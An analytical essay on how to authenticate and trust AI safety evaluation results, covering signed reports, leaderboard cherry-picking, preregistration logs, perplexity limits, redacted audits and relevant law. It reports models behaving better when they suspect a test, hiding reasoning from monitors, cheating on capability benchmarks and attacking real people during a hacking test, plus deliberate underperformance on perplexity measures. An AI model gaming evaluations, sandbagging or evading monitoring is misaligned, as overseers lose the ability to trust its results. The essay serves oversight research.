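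Signatures are also missing from new formats for test results. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, propose a common way to test AI agents built with different software. They acknowledge that the current release produces unsigned reports, which anyone who handles them could edit. They plan to add signatures and hashes of the test definition, the agent's version and the identifiers of the models it used. They also plan a sealed mode that stores the expected answers as commitments, so that the team building the agent can't read them.

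The planned hashes would identify a model only by its name, and a provider can change the weights without changing the name. A tester who reaches the model over the internet has only the name to hash. For a report of this kind to identify the model itself, the provider would have to supply a hash of the weights and some evidence that those weights produced the answers.

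## Signed scores that still mislead: selective reporting and models that recognise tests

Suppose the small company's 98 refusals are authentic in every respect. A secure TEE ran the test, the hardware signed the score, and customers receive the tested weights. The score could still mislead them if the company tested 26 other versions and published only the best result, or if the model refused because it recognised the requests as a test.

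### The private variants before Llama 4

The best-documented case of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents, much as in chess ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for vision models. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they withdrew. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

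To see the effect of repeated testing, researchers submitted one Cohere model twice without telling the operator that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, which had both done well in Cohere's own tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059.

The operator, now called Arena, replied that any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. It added that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operator's first public response did not address cherry-picking.

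Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena (now Arena) gave a developer the results for an unreleased model privately and then removed the model. If the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena marked the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Since Arena updated the policy on 30 April 2026, a developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can retest it. A hash of the weights, committed before the test, would be better evidence than a written assurance, but neither would show how many other variants the developer had tried.

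### How much luck adds to the best of 27 scores

Suppose a developer tests n equally good variants with a true score of μ. Each measured score differs from μ by chance, with a standard error of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be

μ + cₙσ

where cₙ is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, cₙ is about 2.0. With a standard error of 2 points, the best variant will look about 4 points better than it is.

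| Variants tested | cₙ | Average excess if σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. That would cut the excess to 1.7 points, unless the developer tested several sets of three in succession.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the highest score partly reflects a better model. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the excess due to luck is cₙσ²/√(τ² + σ²), and the genuine improvement over an average variant is cₙτ²/√(τ² + σ²). When σ and τ are both 2 points, the best of 27 scores will be about 5.7 points above the average, with half of that gap due to luck. This supports Arena's argument that private testing helps developers find their best models, but readers would still see a score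 almost 3 points too high.

Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about the size of the effect on the leaderboard. Their paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which is inconsistent. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, Arena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 27 scores would be about 10 points too high. The identical Cohere copies had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 such scores would be about 20 points too high.

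Arena also says that the excess fades as new votes arrive, since the developer didn't use those votes to select the model. If the first 3,000 votes give a score 11 points too high and the next 3,000 are unbiased, the combined score will be roughly 5.5 points too high. But the excess stays in a signed safety report, because the developer signs the best score and then stops testing.

### Few results have a second source

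Readers could detect an inflated score if other people had tested the same model. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, and that party was often not the developer. The developer was the only party to report in 15.1 per cent of cases for AI agent benchmarks, 12.5 per cent for general benchmarks and 0.8 per cent for safety benchmarks.

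The safety figure is less reassuring than it looks. The collection draws on public leaderboards, open testing tools and community contributions, so it probably misses many tests that developers describe only in their own safety reports. It also can't include unpublished results.

When different organisations did test the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups of comparable results. Developers also left out details that would help explain such differences. Across 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic fields needed to repeat a test, such as temperature and maximum answer length, and developers had filled in none. A C2PA manifest has room for those settings, but a new format alone is unlikely to make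 developers report them.

Nobody had filled in the field for a link to a preregistered plan, which is written before anyone knows the result and states how the test will be done.

### Committing to the plan before the test

Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials that companies ran and never published. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. A developer could do much the same for a safety test:

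1. The company writes a plan that names the checkpoints, the version of the test, the number of runs, the marking rule and the point at which testing will stop. It computes p = H(plan, r), where r is a long random number, and enters p in a transparency log. Without r, an outsider could guess likely plans and hash them until one matched.
2. Before each run, the company logs the run's number and the hash of the model. If it waited for the score, it could leave out a bad run and give its number to the next one.
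3. After each run, it logs a hash of the full results, including any failure or crash.
4. Every entry contains the hash of the entry before it.
5. When testing ends, the company publishes the plan, r and the results of every run, and the verifier checks them against the log.

If Vᵢ is the model tested in run i, the opening and closing entries look like this:

aᵢ = [i, p, H(Vᵢ), H(bᵢ₋₁)]

bᵢ = [i, H(resultsᵢ), H(aᵢ)]

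Suppose the company runs 27 tests and publishes only run 19, which recorded 98 refusals. Run 19's opening entry contains the number 19 and the hash of run 18's results entry, so the verifier knows to ask for the 18 earlier runs. The log also contains the entries for runs 20 to 27. If the company deletes run 12, the chain breaks, and if it rebuilds the chain, the new log won't match the roots that outside witnesses already hold.

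The company should explain any run that has an opening entry but no results. The computer may have crashed, so the plan should require the company to keep the partial output and repeat the test on the same checkpoint. The company should also number its plans, or it could register several and disclose only the one that went well.

Publishing everything also gives readers a better estimate. If the 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the average of the scores has a standard error of 2/√27, or about 0.4 points. Evaluation Cards leaves such commitments to separate preregistration systems and cites PREP-Eval, a protocol designed for AI evaluations.

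### Rehearsals outside the log

The company can defeat this procedure by testing all 27 variants on a spare computer before it registers anything, then registering a plan for a single run of the best one. The log's numbering has no gaps, every hash matches, and the company publishes the only result the log contains.

Twenty-seven rehearsals of 100 short answers would take less than an hour and cost about 80 cents at the GPU price and speed in the Cambridge trial of sealed tests. No method of measuring undeclared computing is precise enough to detect that. A drug company would find it much harder to hide a trial, because patients and hospital staff take part in it.

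How much a company gains by rehearsing a test before the registered run depends largely on whether the questions change. If the registered run uses new questions, a variant that scored 4 points too high by chance in rehearsal will on average get its true score. If the run repeats the old questions and the model always answers them in the same way, the company knows the signed score in advance. An outside tester should therefore keep the questions secret and draw new ones for each registered run. Sealed hardware like that in Attestable Audits lets the tester do this without seeing the developer's weights.

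New questions protect less against a developer that has learned what kind to expect and trained for them. Singh and colleagues found that testing private variants also gives the developer training data, since it sees the prompts that visitors send. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show a similar gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but many safety tests are also fixed sets of questions marked by an AI model.

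An organisation that runs its own test can at least count the attempts. Every vote on Arena passes through the operator's system, so Arena could sign a statement of how many variants each developer submitted and how each one scored. Singh and colleagues ask it to publish every score permanently. An outside safety tester could adopt the same rule, and if it kept its questions secret, developers could not practise on those exact questions elsewhere.

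### A model that suspects a test

A complete record of honest tests can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

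A model may consider that possibility and behave no differently. But suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and 60 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluation runs and 5 per cent of real conversations, its refusal rates will be:

in the evaluation: 0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 60% ≈ 97%

in real use: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 60% ≈ 62%

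The verifier could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. About four in every 100 runs would qualify, so collecting 100 would take about 2,500 runs. Even then, the model might have recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* provides more direct evidence from researchers who looked inside Anthropic's Mythos and found it recognising tests without any trace in its written reasoning.

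No signature, TEE or log can correct for a model that recognises tests. A model that always refuses and one that refuses only when it suspects a test will give the same answers if both suspect the test. For both models, the hardware can attest that the declared weights produced those answers, and the log can show that the company ran no other registered tests. The mistake is the reader's assumption that the model will behave the same way with customers. Sealing the test might make the problem slightly worse, since an agent in a sandbox with no customers or internet access has more reason to suspect a test.

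### Does the suspicion change behaviour?

Experiments suggest that models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the forum writer peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

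*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was wrong. A single line may have affected Fable 5.2 so strongly because it also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

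All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. A signed safety score can therefore be too low as well as too high, so a verifier can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from every result.

Bad behaviour in a test still deserves to be taken seriously. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important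 evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A signature on the newer models' results would be valid either way.

A model can also get a misleadingly high score on a test of ability by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of completing the difficult task it was set. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers online and decrypt them. A verifier could detect this by reading the full record of the model's actions, so signing that record would be more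 useful than signing only the score.

### Evidence from real use

The most direct check on a test is to compare its results with how the model behaves for customers. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track this gap. The comparison comes too late to inform the release decision, so OpenAI also tries to predict a new model's behaviour from its predecessor's conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations and has the new model continue them. The prompts look like real use because they came from real users. But some dangerous requests are so rare that even a large sample may not contain one, and an agent's work is harder to replay because its tools and files must be simulated too.

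An outside tester with access to the weights could also look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. This is still research, and a method that works on one model may fail on the next. A test result that stays the same under suppression would be much more convincing than one that nobody had checked this way.

The developer holds the customer conversations, so it could choose ones in which its model behaves well. As with test questions, it could rule this out by committing to a whole month of conversations before a public random number determines the sample. The tester would also need to check the number of conversations against another source, such as billing records.

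## Who would sign, and who would check, under the proposals of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Under such an agreement, a company could have to stop because of a single number in its training records. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not.

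### Perplexity as a limit

A language model reads text as tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually followed, its loss is the average

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always hesitated between two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 0.69. Better models have lower figures.

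Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and had published OpenAI's figures. OpenAI takes the measurement after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before later stages such as reinforcement learning. The test text is OpenAI's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

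Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Anthropic also tests on its own code, so the two curves don't show which company's models predict better. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Readers cannot check whether Anthropic left out a fourth.

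### What a signed perplexity figure would have to cover

Suppose two companies agree not to train any model with a loss below 0.70, and each has to send the other a signed figure for every new model. If W is the weights and sk is the signer's private key, the signature would need to cover at least this:

s = Sign(sk, [H(W), H(text), H(tokeniser), H(code), L])

An outside authority would then time-stamp s. Each part closes off a way to cheat:

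| Part of the record | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|
| Weights at the end of pretraining | Measure an earlier, weaker checkpoint |
| Test text | Pick text that is unusually hard to predict |
| Tokeniser | Change the number of tokens over which it averages the loss |
| Measuring code | Show the model less of the preceding text, so that it predicts worse |
| Outside time-stamp | Write the figure months later and backdate it |

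The tokeniser is the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 170. If one tokeniser divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.68 and 0.85, so the first model breaks the limit and the second complies. The loss per character is 0.17 for both, so an agreement should define loss per character. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

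The hash of the pretrained weights, H(W), will not match the model that customers use, because later training changes the weights. The company would also have to sign the later checkpoints and name the pretrained model as their ancestor, following C2PA's guidance for checkpoints. C2PA could hold the whole record, with the loss in a custom assertion.

If the developer signs the result, a rival learns only what loss the developer claims. An outside tester would be a better signer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all frontier companies. The third party could also run the measurement in sealed hardware and sign the result. The zero-knowledge proof in zkLLMPoT would also work, since it lets a developer prove how a fixed checkpoint scores on text that an auditor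 chose afterwards.

The tester would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that knew it could train the model to predict that particular text badly. Under a limit on perplexity, a dishonest developer wants its model to look worse than it is. It would have no reason to train for a high score, since that would push the loss down towards the limit.

### Looking worse on purpose

Larsen and colleagues give an example of how to do this without knowing the text. A developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because it assigns that letter a probability of zero.

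A less obvious version would give some ordinary token a probability of one in a trillion. If that token makes up 1% of the tokens in the test text, each appearance adds ln(10¹²) ≈ 27.6 to the total loss, and together they raise the average by about 0.28. A model whose loss would otherwise be 0.65 would score about 0.93, which is worse than the 2024 model GPT-4o, at about 0.904. The weights, text, code, date and loss in the signed record would all be genuine.

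Larsen and colleagues say that to catch this, auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have a good reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, even though this might raise the model's loss on the next token. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the rules.

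Anthropic's main objection would apply even if nobody cheated, because loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. In Kaplan's examples, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also argues that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

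Kaplan therefore wants companies to track three more things: overall capability after training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would make a more useful limit, but they are harder to authenticate. Anyone with the weights, text and code can recalculate a loss, whereas an estimate of how much AI has sped up a company's research is a judgement, based on interviews, logs and comparisons, that nobody can recalculate. Even when signed, that judgement is only as reliable as the person who made it and the evidence they saw.

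### What METR learned from withheld material

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, made several such judgements about Anthropic in 2026, each with access to non-public material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR the internal one.

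Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Checking a valid signature on the public version would not have revealed this.

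The review relied entirely on a document Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

In March, METR reviewed the unredacted text of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

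METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning. Readers can check only part of the evidence for that conclusion.

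Preparing material for an outsider can also expose a company's honest mistakes. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Its staff had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, they found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. If Anthropic had signed its July statement, the signature would still verify today, even though the statement omitted the fourth incident.

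### Signing a report with missing passages

A fairly simple use of hashes would make redacted reports easier to rely on. The company divides the full report into n passages and pairs each with a long random number r, which keeps outsiders from guessing the contents, as in the commitment to a test plan:

hᵢ = H(passageᵢ, rᵢ)

root = H(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

The company signs the root and gives the reviewer the full text and the random numbers. The reviewer recomputes the root and signs it together with the review. In the public version, the company replaces each withheld passage with its hash and publishes the random numbers for the remaining passages.

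A reader can then recompute the root from the public version. The result shows how many passages are missing and that the reviewer had those same passages. If a court orders the company to reveal a passage, the company cannot substitute a milder one. This scheme would have suited the Opus 4.6 review, for which METR (2026) lists a version of the report with five extra passages among the non-public evidence. It would not have revealed the missing transcripts, because nobody had put them in a report.

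### Auditors with their own keys

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how thoroughly an outsider has checked a company. They range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. C2PA's assurance levels rate only the product that signs, so a developer could sign an unaudited claim at C2PA's highest level. A verifier would want to know both levels, and the auditor should sign the statement of the AAL because the developer has a reason to overstate it.

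METR's October review relied on one document from the company, which falls far short of continuous verification. At the top of the scale, an auditor would need most of the technical methods for checking training, such as replay and independent meters.

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations to check developers. Their signatures would be stronger evidence than a developer's, but how much stronger depends on who chooses and pays the organisations. Credit-rating agencies were also independent of the banks whose mortgage securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis, but the banks paid them and could take their business elsewhere. Many top-rated securities later defaulted. If a developer can choose among several verification organisations, it may pick the most lenient. A regulator could prevent this by assigning an organisation to each developer and paying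 it from a levy on the industry.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November 2026 for laws that put evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's other principles, which include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. Anthropic intends to start admitting evaluators voluntarily, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring them in from several organisations. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how Anthropic divides its computing between different uses.

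Of these arrangements, embedded evaluators have the best chance of noticing what a record leaves out. An outside auditor who receives 27 signed test results can check only those, but an evaluator who works in the building can see the list of jobs on the company's computers, notice a 28th test and question the engineer who ran it. The evaluator could then sign a statement of how many tests the company had run, using a key the company does not hold.

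But evaluators inside a company depend on it for their access, and after a year of working alongside its staff they may find it hard to accuse them of lying. The terms of their contracts matter at least as much as their signing keys. METR's November assessment was useful to outsiders partly because METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. An evaluator should sign a statement of this kind with every report. If the company can forbid that statement, readers cannot tell whether the report has been censored.

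### The case for letting developers sign anyway

Outside evaluators are scarce, and most AI companies have none, but a developer can start signing its own records immediately. The best argument for doing so is that a signature ties a statement to a company and a date, so the company cannot disown the statement if someone later proves it false.

Suppose the small company signs a report of 98 refusals out of 100, although its staff know that the true number was 60. Two years later, an engineer leaves and takes the original results to a regulator. The company cannot claim that the report was a draft or that somebody altered it after its release. The time-stamp also shows that the company made the claim before it won a contract, which may matter in a lawsuit.

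Commitments can also protect the engineer, whose leaked results the company might dismiss as a forgery. If the company's software had automatically published a hash of every results file on the day of the test, the engineer's copy would match one of them, and the company could hardly deny that the file was genuine. The match would also show that the company had the worse result before it signed the better one. This works when the original records were accurate and managers hid them later. If the company falsified the file before hashing it, the engineer's true copy would match none of the hashes, and the regulator would have to weigh an unsigned file against a signed one.

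How much all this deters depends on three quantities. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the falsehood, a the chance that a court can then attribute the statement to the company, and F the penalty. The expected penalty is

d × a × F

A signature raises a but does little to raise d, the chance of discovery, which depends on whistleblowers, auditors and accidents. Suppose F is $300 million, d is 5 per cent, and a signature raises a from 80 per cent to 100 per cent. The expected penalty rises from $12 million to $15 million. Doubling d to 10 per cent would then raise it to $30 million. Spending on inspectors or whistleblower rewards would therefore probably deter more than better signatures would.

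For public claims, a is already close to 100 per cent. A company that publishes a safety score on its website cannot plausibly deny it later, because journalists and web archives keep copies. Signatures add most to files that companies send privately to customers, auditors and regulators.

Attribution also doesn't prove intent. Anthropic's July list of incidents was incomplete because a search had missed some files, and a signature can't show whether such an omission was a mistake or a lie. To find that a company lied, a court needs evidence of what the company knew, such as dated internal results.

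A named person's signature would have more force than a company's. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one. C2PA's default certificates name products, not people, so a regulator that wanted this personal accountability would also have to require an officer's signature.

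Signing also adds liability, and a company's lawyers may respond by making its statements vaguer, so that "98 of 100 requests" becomes "a high rate of refusal". A rule would have to specify which figures companies must report, or the most careful firms might disclose less than they do now.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation that describes how the model was trained and tested and includes evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Act does not require a digital signature or an outside time-stamp on these records. Its rule on machine-readable marks, which has drawn many companies to C2PA, covers AI-generated content such as images.

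The Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes a little closer. Companies that sign up agree to keep the documentation for ten years after a model's release and to protect it from "unintended alterations". That covers accidental changes, such as those caused by a disk failure or an employee's mistake, but doesn't stop a company from deliberately altering its own documentation.

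EU law is stronger on penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The Commission need only prove negligence, not intent to mislead. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, as in the example above.

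California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. However, it excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is at most $50,000 per violation, which is trivial to a frontier developer, though damage to its reputation could cost much more. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require a hash of that information, so the attorney general would have trouble proving that the company had changed it.

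New York's legislature went further when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them, but did not require them to sign the records. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Some of these duties depend on the developer's count of training operations. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer operations than that in a single training run. For a model near the threshold, a small change in the count could determine whether the company has to publish a safety report.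 A cloud provider's signed statement of computing use, or readings from a meter that the developer does not control, would be valuable evidence in such a case.

Regulators could, at little cost, make existing records much harder to rewrite without detection by requiring each developer to submit a hash of its technical documentation and test results on the day it releases a model. The company would keep the files, and a regulator that asked for them three years later could check whether anyone had changed them since.
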